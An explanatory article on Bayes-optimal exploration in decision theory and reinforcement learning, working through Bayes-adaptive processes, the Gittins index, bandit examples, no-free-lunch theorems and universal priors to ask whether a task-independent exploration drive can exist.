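# Is there an optimal way to explore that does not depend on the task? Bayes-optimal exploration, task priors and reward-general drives

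## Exploration, task priors and the question of a general drive

In decision theory and machine learning, exploration means choosing actions for the information they bring rather than for their immediate reward. An oil company that drills a test well is exploring, and so is a chess player who tries an unfamiliar opening in a friendly game. Exploring uses time or money that could have gone to the best option already known, so an agent with limited time has to decide how much information to gather, and about what.

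Bayesian decision theory defines optimal exploration exactly, but only relative to a task prior, which is a probability distribution over the tasks the agent may face. A different prior will often call for different exploration. This is in tension with the idea of a general exploration drive, a disposition to seek information that would serve an agent well whatever its reward. The idea may be incoherent, or it may loosely describe something real that training on a very broad range of tasks could approximate, depending largely on how the drive is defined.

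The question matters outside reinforcement learning because some writers on advanced AI expect agents with almost any goal to seek information. Bostrom (2012) gives the general form of their argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

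### Known and unknown tasks

Someone who has started a job in an unfamiliar town has to pick a place for lunch every working day. She is the agent. Her state includes where she is and which places are open when she chooses, and her actions are the places she can walk to. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, here the pleasure of the meal less its price, and she wants to maximize the sum of these numbers over her stay. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "the canteen on Mondays, otherwise the noodle bar". A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, the same lunch counts 95% as much tomorrow as today, and about 36% as much in twenty days.

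If she knew the quality of every kitchen, she would only have to plan. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard model of such a problem, the Markov decision process. Its main parts are states, actions, a reward function and the dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next. The dynamics and reward function together make up a task.

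The newcomer does not know which task she is in. Her prior is the probability she gives each possibility before her first lunch, and her posterior is the probability she gives it after seeing evidence. Suppose she expects 10% of untried places to be excellent, and that 80% of excellent places have a queue at noon, compared with 20% of the rest. If she sees a queue, she can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each prior probability by the chance of a queue in that case (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) and then rescaling the results to sum to one. She should therefore raise the probability that the place is excellent from 10% to about 31%.

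In a monograph on controlling systems whose behaviour is partly unknown, van Hee (1978) notes that a policy that is best in every possible town exists only in trivial situations. A rule that does best where the noodle bar is excellent will waste a lunch where it is poor. Choosing a policy therefore requires some way of trading one possible town against another, and van Hee considers two. The Bayes criterion picks the policy with the highest average reward under the prior, and the minimax criterion picks the policy with the best worst case. Van Hee prefers the Bayes criterion, partly because minimax has some odd implications, and points out that a prior need not be a belief and can instead be a set of weights for how much each possibility matters to the decision maker.

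An exception is an agent that cares only about its average reward per step over an endless run, which does not need a prior. Van Hee surveys work from the 1970s that constructed strategies for this case at least as good as any other for every value of the unknown quantity. This is possible because a finite period of learning cannot lower an average over an infinite future, provided that the agent can always recover from its experiments. With discounting or a deadline, learning does sacrifice some reward, so the agent needs a prior again.

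### The Bayes-adaptive decision process

With a prior in hand, a learning problem becomes a planning problem, a point that Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, put at the centre of their account. The trick is to enlarge the state. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the Bayes-adaptive decision process (BAMDP, with an M for Markov) as one whose state is a pair (s, h). Here s is the physical state and h is the history, that is, every state, action and reward the agent has observed so far. The actions stay as they were. The reward for an action a is now an average over all the candidate tasks M, with the current posterior as weights:

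R(s, h, a) = Σ p(M | h) · R_M(s, a), summing over M

The transition probabilities are posterior averages in the same way, and each step also adds the latest action, reward and state to the history. The highest expected total reward that any policy can reach from (s, h) then satisfies

V(s, h) = max over a of { R(s, h, a) + γ · E[V(s′, h′)] }

where γ is the discount factor, s′ the next physical state and h′ the lengthened history. A policy that attains this maximum is Bayes-optimal.

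For the newcomer, two Tuesdays with the same weather and the same places open are different states if she has tried the noodle bar before only one of them. She does not know how good the untried places are, but she can plan without knowing this because she knows her own history and, given her prior, the probability of each thing she might observe next.

Histories grow without limit, but they can sometimes be compressed. In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, Bellman and Kalaba consider a disturbance that is either 1 or 0 with a fixed but unknown probability. Given the prior, the counts of ones and zeros hold all the information the history contains about that probability.

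### Planning through one's own learning

Lidayan and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand. A caterpillar hatches on a weed, where each step of eating brings a reward of 21. Each move to or from a nearby bush subtracts 5 from the reward. There is a 0.1 probability that the bush yields 150 per step; otherwise it yields nothing. The discount factor is 0.95, so eating the weed forever is worth 21 / (1 − 0.95) = 420.

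Suppose the caterpillar compares only fixed plans, which ignore what it finds on the way. Staying on the weed is worth 420. Moving to the bush permanently is worth 280, because the bush has no food nine times in ten. Shuttling between the two plants without eating is worth −100. Staying has the highest value, so a caterpillar that chooses this way never finds out whether the bush has food.

The caterpillar can also plan to go to the bush, take a bite, stay if there is food and return to the weed if there is not. From the first bite onward, this plan is worth 3,000 if there is food. If there is none, it is worth about 374, which covers the empty bite, the walk back and the weed from then on. Weighting these values by the prior gives 637. One step of discounting and the penalty for the walk reduce that to 600, well above 420. The whole gain comes from the caterpillar planning to return if it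 finds no food. In this sense, a Bayes-optimal policy takes its own future learning into account when it plans.

The value of information is the increase in expected reward that comes from being able to act on an observation. Lidayan and colleagues compute it for a history h as V(s, h) minus V(s, h₀), where h₀ is the agent's initial knowledge. An agent may learn many facts from hours of television, but the value of that information is zero if none of the facts can help it get more reward.

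Many practical methods leave out this quantity. They find the best policy under current beliefs, act on it, update the beliefs and repeat. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace this method to a 1965 report by Cozzolino and colleagues. The report had already noted that if a very good policy looks bad at first, the method may never collect the evidence that would show otherwise, which is the same error the caterpillar makes with the fixed plans.

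The same calculation can favour not exploring. If the discount factor is 0.8 instead of 0.95, the weed is worth 105 and the trip to the bush only about 100. If the discount factor stays at 0.95 but the chance of a rich bush falls from 10% to 2%, the trip is worth about 400 and the weed still 420. In both cases the Bayes-optimal caterpillar eats weed for life, even though there may be seven times as much food a few steps away. Given its prior, this is not a mistake. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* states the general rule that a Bayes-adaptive policy explores when the expected benefit of resolving an uncertainty exceeds the expected cost.

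Duff and Barto give the example of two biased coins and twenty flips, where the aim is to see as many heads as possible. Early on, it can be worthwhile to flip the coin with the worse record to learn more about it. On the twentieth flip this is no longer worthwhile, because no flips remain in which to use the knowledge. The benefit side of the rule in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is then zero, even if it is still unclear which coin is better.

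*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, also notes that a Bayes-optimal policy generally earns less than the policy that is optimal for the true task. In the original example, a caterpillar that knew from the start what the bush held would average about 662, compared with 600 for one that has to find out by looking.

Bellman and Kalaba published this idea in 1959, pairing the physical state with what they called an information pattern. Martin developed methods for computing such policies in 1967, and Duff's dissertation on the same problem, *Optimal learning* (2002), used the name "Bayes-adaptive", which became the usual one. These policies have always been hard to compute because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Van Hee reports that even Martin's examples with two states and two actions took a great deal of computing time. Exact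 solutions are practical for a few special classes, such as the bandit problems that the Gittins index solves. For other problems, the Bayes-optimal policy is mainly a standard for judging methods that need less computation.

### Training tasks as a prior

Meta-reinforcement learning replaces much of that computation with training. In the formalisation given by Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the designer specifies a distribution over tasks, which may differ in their rewards and dynamics. Training repeatedly draws a task, lets an agent adapt to it, scores the result and adjusts whatever all the tasks share. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with a robot chef that practises in many kitchens so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The chef may learn to open every cabinet on arrival, where an untrained one would move at random. If every reward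 counts from the first step, the training objective is exactly the objective of the BAMDP, with the distribution of training tasks as the task prior. The best behaviour changes if the chef first gets some practice that doesn't count towards its score. It can then search all the drawers before it starts cooking, whereas a chef whose rewards count from the start does better to look for utensils while the water boils. How close trained agents come to the Bayes-optimal policy has to be determined by experiment. With or without the initial practice, training on more kinds of kitchen gives the agent a broader prior, but its exploration still depends on that prior.

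### Three readings of a reward-independent drive

An exploration drive that does not depend on reward can mean at least three things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

(1) *A universal ranking* would order information sources from most to least worth consulting, and the same order would be right for every reward function. This is a strong requirement. Beck and colleagues observe that the decorations on a kitchen wall can carry information about the task and still be irrelevant to a robot that has to cook. A robot rewarded for dusting picture frames would look at the walls first and ignore the drawers. A single ranking is more plausible for a restricted set of sources, for instance where one source reveals everything that another does and consulting it loses no more reward.

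(2) *Information as an end in itself.* The agent prefers to learn, whether or not it can use what it learns. Designers can create this preference by adding an exploration bonus, such as a reward for information gain (the reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits). *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines rewards of this kind on the agent's current beliefs and treats exploration as a task that complements the original one. This is coherent, but the bonus is itself a reward, so the agent now maximises a different total, and information gain can differ from the value of information. A caterpillar with a large enough bonus would inspect the bush even when the expected food did not justify the trip. Lidayan and colleagues interpret many such bonuses as rough signals of the value of information, which are useful because common learning algorithms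 underestimate that value. On this view, a bonus is good to the extent that it tracks the value of information under the original reward.

(3) *A policy for a stated set of rewards.* The most modest reading is that one exploration policy does well, on average or in the worst case, over a specified set of reward functions. Beck and colleagues describe a company that trains its robot chef in a standard kitchen and then sells it to customers whose wishes it does not know. If the company weights the possible wishes and aims for the best average, those weights are part of a task prior, and the Bayesian definition applies unchanged. If it aims for the best worst case, it no longer has to choose the weights. A prior can still enter, though, since Fellows and colleagues mention a minimax prior, the worst distribution over tasks that an agent could face. With either aim, the company must decide which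 customers to count, and including people who only bake bread may change which cupboard the robot should search first.

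## Exactly solved problems: how prior and reward determine when to explore

Mathematicians can write down the whole Bayes-optimal policy for a few small problems. They can then change the prior, the reward or the time available, one at a time, and see how each affects exploration. Most of these are bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The agent picks one of several options at each step. It does not know how rewarding each option is, and it learns about an option only by picking it.

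### A single untried option

Suppose the newcomer has only two places to eat. The canteen gives her a reward of c every day, where c is between 0 and 1. She has never tried the noodle bar. With probability p it is good and gives her 1 on every visit; otherwise it gives her 0 on every visit, so she learns which after one visit. Her discount factor is γ.

Eating at the canteen forever is worth c/(1 − γ). If she tries the noodle bar and it is good, she will stay with it, for a total of 1/(1 − γ). If it is bad, she gets nothing that day and goes back to the canteen from the next day on, which is worth γc/(1 − γ). Trying it once is better than never trying it when

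p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p) · γc/(1 − γ) > c/(1 − γ)

Multiplying by 1 − γ and collecting the terms in c gives

c < p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

She has no reason to delay the visit. She learns nothing from a day at the canteen, so she would face the same choice with the same beliefs the next day.

With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.526. She expects only 0.1 from her first visit to the noodle bar, but she should still go if it means missing a canteen lunch worth up to five times as much. If she is less patient, with γ = 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.182. If γ stays at 0.9 but she thinks the noodle bar is ten times less likely to be good (p = 0.01), it drops to 0.092. So if the canteen lunch is worth 0.3, she should try the noodle bar only in the first case.

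A deadline affects the threshold here much as discounting does. If she will be in town for n days and does not discount, the same reasoning gives a threshold of np/(1 + (n − 1)p), which is the formula above with γ = 1 − 1/n. A discount factor of 0.9 therefore gives the same threshold as a stay of ten days, and 0.5 the same as a stay of two. On her last day, as on the last of the twenty coin flips, the threshold is the expected reward, p.

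Two priors with the same average payoff can also call for different choices if they differ in whether one good day makes others more likely. Suppose she already knows that the noodle bar is good on a random one day in ten. The expected reward of a visit is still 0.1, but a visit now teaches her nothing about the next one, so the threshold is 0.1 whatever her discount factor. If the canteen is worth 0.3, she should never go to the noodle bar.

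### The same beliefs with a different reward

Now suppose her beliefs stay fixed at p = 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the canteen is worth 0.4 per visit. Never leaving the canteen is worth 4.0 in total, and trying the noodle bar is worth 4.24, so she tries it. If she liked noodles half as much, a good noodle bar would give her 0.5 per visit, the threshold would halve to 0.263, and the trial would be worth only 3.74. She would then stay at the canteen, even though her beliefs about the noodle bar had not changed. Halving every reward, including the canteen's, would not have changed her choice, because it depends on how the noodle bar's possible payoff compares with the canteen's.

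In another variant, the noodle bar serves either only noodles or only rice, again with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and she enjoys both equally. She would learn which from one visit. The information gain is the same as before, about 0.47 bits, but neither result could change where she eats the next day, so the value of the information is zero. An exploration bonus for information gain would be the same size in all of these cases.

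Reward can also reverse the order in which an agent should consult two sources. *The Gittins Index*, a tutorial by Scully and Terenin (2025), gives an example of a problem that economists call Pandora's box. The agent can pay to open closed boxes, and at the end it keeps one prize. One box is already open and holds 10. Box 1 costs 1 to open and holds either 14 or nothing, with equal probability. Box 2 also costs 1 to open and holds 18 with probability 1/5, or nothing otherwise.

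The agent can open both boxes and should start with box 2, because that plan is worth 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with box 1. If box 2 is empty, box 1 is still worth opening, but if the agent starts with box 1 and finds 14, opening box 2 is no longer worth the cost. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose box 1, which improves on the 10 in hand by 1 on average after the cost, compared with 0.6 for box 2.

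Suppose next that the agent values the big prize in box 2 at 16 instead of 18, while the costs and probabilities stay the same. Starting with box 1 is now worth 11.1 and starting with box 2 is worth 11.0, so the best order has reversed. No universal ranking of these two boxes can be right for both agents, even though they differ only in how much they value one prize.

The choice of reward changes how a clinical trial should assign patients to treatments. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, compared ordinary randomisation with bandit rules that aim to cure as many of the trial's own patients as possible. The bandit rules sent more patients to the better treatments, but the trials had low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real difference between treatments. A researcher who wants a reliable verdict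 for later patients has to keep testing a treatment that looks worse, even after a doctor with the same beliefs who cares only about the patients in the trial would have stopped using it. At the time, Villar and colleagues knew of no trial that had used the bandit rules.

### The Gittins index

With one untried option and a known fallback, a single threshold determines when to explore. With many untried options, it is enough to compute a threshold for each option separately, so the agent doesn't need a plan that covers every combination of results. This problem had a reputation for being hopeless. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, retells a story in which a well-known researcher, asked by a colleague how he would react to news of a solution, replied that this was not the kind of problem that can have one. Gittins and Jones had presented the solution in 1972, and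 they published it in 1974.

The threshold is now called the Gittins index. Let x be the state of an option, which in a learning problem is everything the agent has found out about it so far, and let r(x) be the expected reward from picking it once in that state. Let τ be a stopping rule, that is, a rule for when to give the option up that uses only what the agent has seen by then. The index is

G(x) = sup over τ ≥ 1 of E[ Σ γᵗ r(xₜ) ] / E[ Σ γᵗ ], with both sums running from t = 0 to τ − 1

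where "sup" means the highest value that any stopping rule can reach or approach. The top line is the expected discounted reward until the agent gives up, and the bottom line is the expected discounted time. So the index is the best average reward per step that the option can offer to an agent that is free to leave.

*Gittins' Index Theorem* (Singla, 2022) gives an example with no uncertainty. An option gives rewards of 1, 10, 1, 1 and then nothing, and γ is 0.5. Leaving after one step gives an average of 1, leaving after two gives (1 + 5)/(1 + 0.5) = 4, and leaving after three gives about 3.6. The index is the highest average, 4. For the noodle bar, the best stopping rule is to try it once and stay only if it is good. The numerator is then p/(1 − γ), the denominator is p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p), and the ratio is the threshold derived above.

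Equivalently, the index is the sure payment per step at which the agent is indifferent between taking that payment from now on and picking the uncertain option at least once more. Scully and Terenin treat this comparison of an uncertain option with an equivalent certain one as the theory's central idea.

The theorem is that an agent maximises its expected discounted reward by always picking the option with the highest current index. Surprisingly, an option's index depends only on that option and the discount factor, not on the other options. This reduces the computation needed. For three treatments, a discount factor of 0.9 and a horizon cut off at 100 patients, the formulas that Villar and colleagues give imply about 1.1 billion calculations for ordinary dynamic programming and 4,851 for the index, which a fourth treatment would not increase.

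### Why the highest index wins

Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, found a proof that needs almost no algebra. In it, a casino charges a gambler a fee each time she picks an option. The option's Gittins index is its fair charge, the highest fee per step at which she would still agree to play it at least once, with the right to stop whenever she likes. After enough bad results, the fair charge falls below the fee and she would rather stop. The casino never raises a fee, but at this point it lowers the fee to the new fair charge, so that continuing is just worthwhile for her.

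At the noodle bar, with p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the fee starts at 0.526. Nine times in ten the bar is bad, so the gambler loses 0.526 on the first visit and the fee then drops to zero. One time in ten the bar is good, and she earns 1 − 0.526 = 0.474 a day from the first visit on, a discounted total of 4.74. Her expected gain, 0.1 × 4.74, equals her expected loss, 0.9 × 0.526, so she breaks even on average.

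If she can choose among many options, she still cannot make an expected profit by switching between them, because she cannot make one on any single option. Her expected reward is therefore at most the total fees she expects to pay. Each option's fees never rise, and their sequence does not depend on when she plays it. Because later fees count for less, the total is largest if she always picks the option with the highest current fee. In an example from Weber's lecture slides, one option has fees of 10, 10, 9, 5 and so on, and another has fees of 20, 15, 7, 4 and so on. Paying them in the order 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7 and onward gives the largest discounted total.

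A gambler who always plays the option with the highest index pays the fees in this order. She breaks even, because she leaves an option only when its index has fallen to a new low, and so never leaves one while it is earning her a profit. Her reward therefore equals the largest total of fees anyone could pay, and no other policy can earn more.

### Index values for an unknown success rate

One try rarely reveals how good an option is. Suppose that a drug cures each patient with a fixed but unknown probability, that a cure is worth 1, and that the agent starts with a uniform prior, which treats every cure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The expected cure rate is then 0.5. If the agent knew the rate was 0.5, the drug's index would be 0.5. With the uniform prior, the index is 0.703 at a discount factor of 0.9, according to Weber's slides, and 0.870 at a discount factor of 0.99, according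 to Villar and colleagues. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should therefore try the new drug even if it already has one that works 85% of the time.

Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, call the gap between the index and the expected immediate reward the learning component. Here it is 0.20 for the less patient agent and 0.37 for the more patient one. It shrinks as results come in, though not at the same rate for both agents:

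| Results so far, from a uniform prior | Expected cure rate | Index at γ = 0.9 | Index at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.703 | 0.870 |
| 1 cure, 2 failures | 0.40 | 0.516 | 0.673 |
| 5 cures, 5 failures | 0.50 | 0.558 | 0.650 |

An agent choosing between the drugs in the last two rows should pick the one with ten results if its discount factor is 0.9 and the one with three results if its discount factor is 0.99, even though the prior, data and reward per cure are the same in both cases. *Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Goel and Yan, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which one option has an expected success rate of 1/3 and very little data, and the other has a rate of 1/2 and about 200 results. An agent that cares only about the present should pick the option with more data, while an agent with a discount factor extremely close to 1 should pick the one with less.

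Gittins and Wang also proved that, of two options with the same expected immediate reward, the more uncertain one has the larger learning component, both for success rates like these and for normally distributed rewards. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* similarly shows that the index never falls as the variance of the prior rises. These results are about as close as the exact theory comes to a general rule of curiosity, that an agent should try the option it knows less about when other things are equal. The rule has the same form for every reward function, but it concerns uncertainty about reward, so two agents with different tastes will often apply it to different options. It also doesn't specify how much reward an agent should give up to learn.

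The prior can still matter when an agent is very patient. It nearly stops mattering for the noodle bar, because the threshold approaches 1 for every p above zero as γ approaches 1, so a sufficiently patient newcomer will try the place however unlikely it is to be good. With normally distributed rewards, the prior continues to matter. According to *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019), an option's index then approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about its average reward as γ approaches 1. At a discount factor of 0.999, that is the value the agent thinks the true average has a one in a thousand chance of exceeding, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Doubling the standard deviation of the prior doubles this margin. As the agent becomes more patient, the index depends less on the middle of the prior and more on its upper tail,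 which is usually the part people have the least evidence about.

### Where the theorem stops

Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, describe the theorem as perhaps the most powerful result on bandit problems. They also state that it assumes independent options, an infinite horizon, and geometric discounting, which means a constant discount factor. The proof relies on each of these conditions, and also on options staying unchanged when the agent does not pick them.

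*Discounting.* *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives an example with two rounds and no discounting in which the index rule is not optimal. The agent's prior for the first option's average reward has mean 0 and variance 1, and its prior for the second option's has variance 1/2. The index rule starts with the second option if that option's expected reward is above 0.082, but the Bayes-optimal agent does so only above 0.116. The proof that the index rule is optimal fails here because an option left for later has fewer rounds in which the agent can benefit from having tried it, so its index falls while it waits. In Lattimore's simulations with two options and short horizons, though, the index rule and the optimal policy behaved almost identically. When the agent knows one of the two options completely, an index rule that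 Bradt and colleagues published in 1956 is exactly optimal even with a fixed number of rounds.

*Independence.* An agent has ten options, exactly one of which gives a reward of 1 at every step while the others give nothing. It can also consult a map, which gives no reward but shows which option is the good one. With γ = 0.9, consulting the map first is worth 9, and trying the options one after another is worth about 6.5. But the map's index is zero, because an option's index includes only the reward from that option itself. An agent that followed the index would therefore never look at the map. This is a serious gap for a general theory of exploration, because much of what people do to inform themselves, such as reading manuals or asking for directions, resembles looking at the map.

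*Options change only when chosen.* If options change while the agent is busy elsewhere, the problem is called a restless bandit. Whittle extended the index to this case, but Scully and Terenin note that its guarantees tend to be much weaker than optimality. A penalty for switching between options also puts a problem outside the theorem, because an option's appeal then depends on whether the agent is already there. Glazebrook and Minty (2009), in *A Generalized Gittins Index*, call the problem with switching penalties "famously intractable". The caterpillar pays a walking penalty, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover it either. Its problem is easy only because it has a single uncertain option and learns all about it from one bite.

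A further condition is that the agent has only one way to use each option. Suppose that in Pandora's problem the agent may also take a closed box without looking inside. Box 1 above costs 1 to open and holds 14 or nothing. If the agent's best alternative is worth less than 2, it should take the box unopened. Between 2 and 12 it should pay to look, and above 12 it should ignore the box. Whether to look no longer depends on the box alone, and finding the best policy for many such boxes is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

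### Present use of the index

Scully and Terenin call the optimality theorem "rather fragile", but they still see a use for the index where the theorem does not apply. Their main example is Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, such as the best settings for a machine-learning system. Nearby inputs tend to give similar results, so the options are not independent and the theorem does not apply. Scully and Terenin report benchmarks in which an index rule that treats each input as a box in Pandora's problem matched or beat most rival methods. Nobody has yet proved how far such a rule can fall short of the best policy, and the index remains hard to compute when an option has infinitely many possible states.

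*The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński, 2026) lists data collection by drones, distributed machine learning and adaptive clinical trials among recent applications of the index. The paper's own model uses the form of the index for a problem in which the agent has nothing to learn about its options, so the model has no bearing on exploration.

The solved problems show that the best exploration can change, or stop altogether, when the prior, the reward or the time available changes, and they do so without the sweeping assumptions of the no-free-lunch theorems. They are only weak evidence of how much it changes, because that depends on the numbers chosen for each problem. The threshold for the noodle bar, for example, can be almost anything between 0 and 1.

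It is unclear whether the solved cases overstate or understate how much a single, fixed way of exploring would lose across the many tasks of a rich environment. They may overstate the loss because independence rules out discoveries such as the map, which would help an agent whichever of the ten options turned out to be the good one. But they may also understate it, because the newcomer has only one thing to find out, while an agent in a large environment could spend all its time learning facts that don't affect any of its rewards.

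## Theorems against optimality without a prior

The Gittins index and the noodle-bar threshold both depend on a prior. An agent that has no idea what tasks it will face might hope to do without one by exploring in a way that works well for any task. The best-known theorems on whether this is possible are weaker than their reputation suggests. The more damaging results concern agents whose priors are about as broad as anyone knows how to make them.

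### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered algorithms that search a finite set of options. At each step an algorithm picks an option it has not tested, observes its value, and uses everything observed so far to pick the next one. An assignment f gives every option a value from a finite list. The theorem is that

Σ P(d | f, m, a), summed over all possible assignments f

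is the same for every algorithm a, where d is the sequence of values found in the first m tests. Any measure of performance that depends only on d therefore has the same average for all algorithms. If the aim is to find high values, an algorithm that climbs towards them does no better on average than one that heads for low values, or one that picks at random.

Suppose a town has three untested lunch places, each either good or bad, which makes eight possible towns. One newcomer tries the first place, then the second if the first was good or the third if it was bad. Another tries the third place and then the second, regardless of the result. Each newcomer finds two good places in exactly two of the eight towns, and each of the other three sequences of results (good then bad, bad then good, bad then bad) also occurs in two towns.

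Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a version for learners that see the correct labels of some items and must guess the rest. If every way of labelling the items is equally likely, every learner's expected error rate on the unseen items is (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of possible labels. With two labels the rate is 1/2, the same as for guessing. This is because each item's label is independent of the others under a uniform prior over all labellings, so the probability of any particular label for an unseen item is 1/k both before and after the learner sees the data.

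No-free-lunch theorems also hold for some non-uniform priors. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the untested options must be interchangeable, meaning that any two assignments containing the same values in a different order are equally likely. This condition is exact. Ten options meet it if exactly one is good and each is equally likely to be the good one. When n of N options are good, finding a good one takes (N + 1)/(n + 1) tests on average, so here it takes 5.5, regardless of the order in which the agent tests them.

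### Which place to try, and when to stop

The theorem counts only tests of new options, so it applies to exploration less broadly than it seems to. Wolpert and Macready excluded repeat tests because many search algorithms wastefully return to points they have already tested. But a newcomer who returns to a good lunch place isn't wasting anything, since being able to go back is her whole reason to explore.

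Suppose that the quality of each place is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and that she will never run out of new places. This is a fine-grained version of the uniform prior. Let g be the highest average reward per day, with discounting, that she can expect before she has settled anywhere. Her next lunch is worth 1/2 on average. From the day after, she has the better of two things, that place for good or a continued search, so

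g = (1 − γ)/2 + γ(1 + g²)/2

where (1 + g²)/2 is the average of the larger of g and the new place's quality. The solution is g = (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ. With a discount factor of 0.9 it is 0.76, so she should keep trying new places until she finds one better than 0.76 and then stay. This policy is worth 7.6 in total. Settling at the first place she tries is worth 5.0, and so is trying a new place every day forever. Which new place she picks on a given day makes no difference, exactly as the theorem implies, but when she stops makes a large difference. With a discount factor of 0.5 she should settle for anything above 0.59.

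Now suppose that the quality of every place changes at random each night. Exploration is then worthless, as it was with the noodle bar that was good only on random days, and every policy is worth 5.0. Wolpert and Macready proved a second theorem for a similar case, which shows that all algorithms perform equally well after the first test when averaged over all the ways values might change from step to step. So a uniform prior over fixed assignments does assume some structure, namely that places stay the same, and this assumption alone can make exploration worthwhile.

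The theorem also does not cover sources like the map that the Gittins index undervalues. The map is not interchangeable with the options it describes, so the theorem does not imply that it is equal to them in value.

### The uniform prior as an assumption

The main reply to these theorems is that a uniform prior over assignments is a strong and implausible assumption. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that people have classified as blue for a thousand years. Under a uniform prior over its possible colours at each time, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) makes the more general objection that a uniform prior puts the vast majority of its weight on functions that are nearly random.

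Igel and Toussaint add that the theorem's condition is rarely met. With three places that are each good or bad, 15 of the 255 possible non-empty sets of towns meet it, and with four places only 31 of 65,535 do. Real problems aren't drawn at random from a list of sets, so these counts are weak evidence about them. Igel and Toussaint argue more convincingly that in most real problems some options are neighbours, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. If the best and worst places in town are never next door to each other, the places are no longer interchangeable, and a good lunch at one is some evidence about the place next door.

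Wolpert and Macready wrote that practitioners' problems certainly do not have a uniform prior, but they argued that the existence of structure does not by itself justify any particular algorithm. A newcomer who is told that the town has some pattern, but not which one, still has no reason to start on one street rather than another. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) supports this with a version of the theorem in which all algorithms perform equally when averaged over all possible priors. But a uniform average over priors amounts to a uniform prior over assignments, so the same objection applies to the uniform weighting of priors.

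Wolpert explains why some algorithms do well in practice by writing an algorithm's performance as the inner product of two lists of numbers. One list describes how the algorithm behaves on each problem, and the other gives the probability of each problem. The more closely the lists align, the better the algorithm performs. The prior behind a good method may be hard to write down. Wolpert imagines a scientist who tests several methods on held-out data and then uses the one that did worst. Averaged over all problems, this works as well as using the one that did best. He finds it hard to imagine any scientist doing this, and concludes that scientists share an undisputed implicit prior that nobody has managed to express.

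Lattimore and Hutter propose a prior that assumes some structure without specifying which kind. It gives more weight to patterns that a short computer program can produce. The length of the shortest program that produces a pattern is called its Kolmogorov complexity. A very short program can produce a string of a million ones, whereas a record of a million coin tosses would probably need a program of about a million bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents this kind of prior as a compromise between Epicurus, who wanted to keep every theory consistent with the observations, and Occam, who wanted to keep only the simplest.

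With two labels and enough items, a learner with this prior can achieve an expected error rate below 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter call this result extremely weak, and doubt that even the best algorithm would do well without good training data. In one of their examples, the items are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the correct label is the first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0, and be wrong about all the others. If a coin toss decides whether it sees each string, it will very likely label every string correctly. So even a learner whose prior favours simple patterns needs varied data, which an active agent has to gather by exploring.

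Wolpert answers that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems are likely, so it is consistent with his theorems. This is compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's position, since they want a single assumption broad enough for every interesting domain. On either view, an agent trained on many tasks should explore less well once the tasks no longer share any structure, and researchers can test this on trained networks.

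Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, reaches a similar conclusion without using a probability distribution. In his simplest case, a learner sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one at a time, and succeeds if from some point on it predicts every next digit correctly. Any method succeeds on a countable set of sequences and fails on an uncountable one, including some sequences where another method succeeds. Most of those failures are on sequences that no computer program could generate. When Belot restricts both the sequences and the methods to computable ones, failures are still far more common than successes, in a sense he makes precise. His results concern prediction, and an agent that must also choose what to observe has a harder problem.

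### The dogmatic prior

A universal prior gives positive probability to every computable environment. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000 and that no computer can run exactly, is the Bayes-optimal policy for a universal prior that gives more weight to simpler environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under that prior, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. This prior would be a good candidate for a neutral one, if any prior could count as neutral, because it rules out nothing that a computer could simulate.

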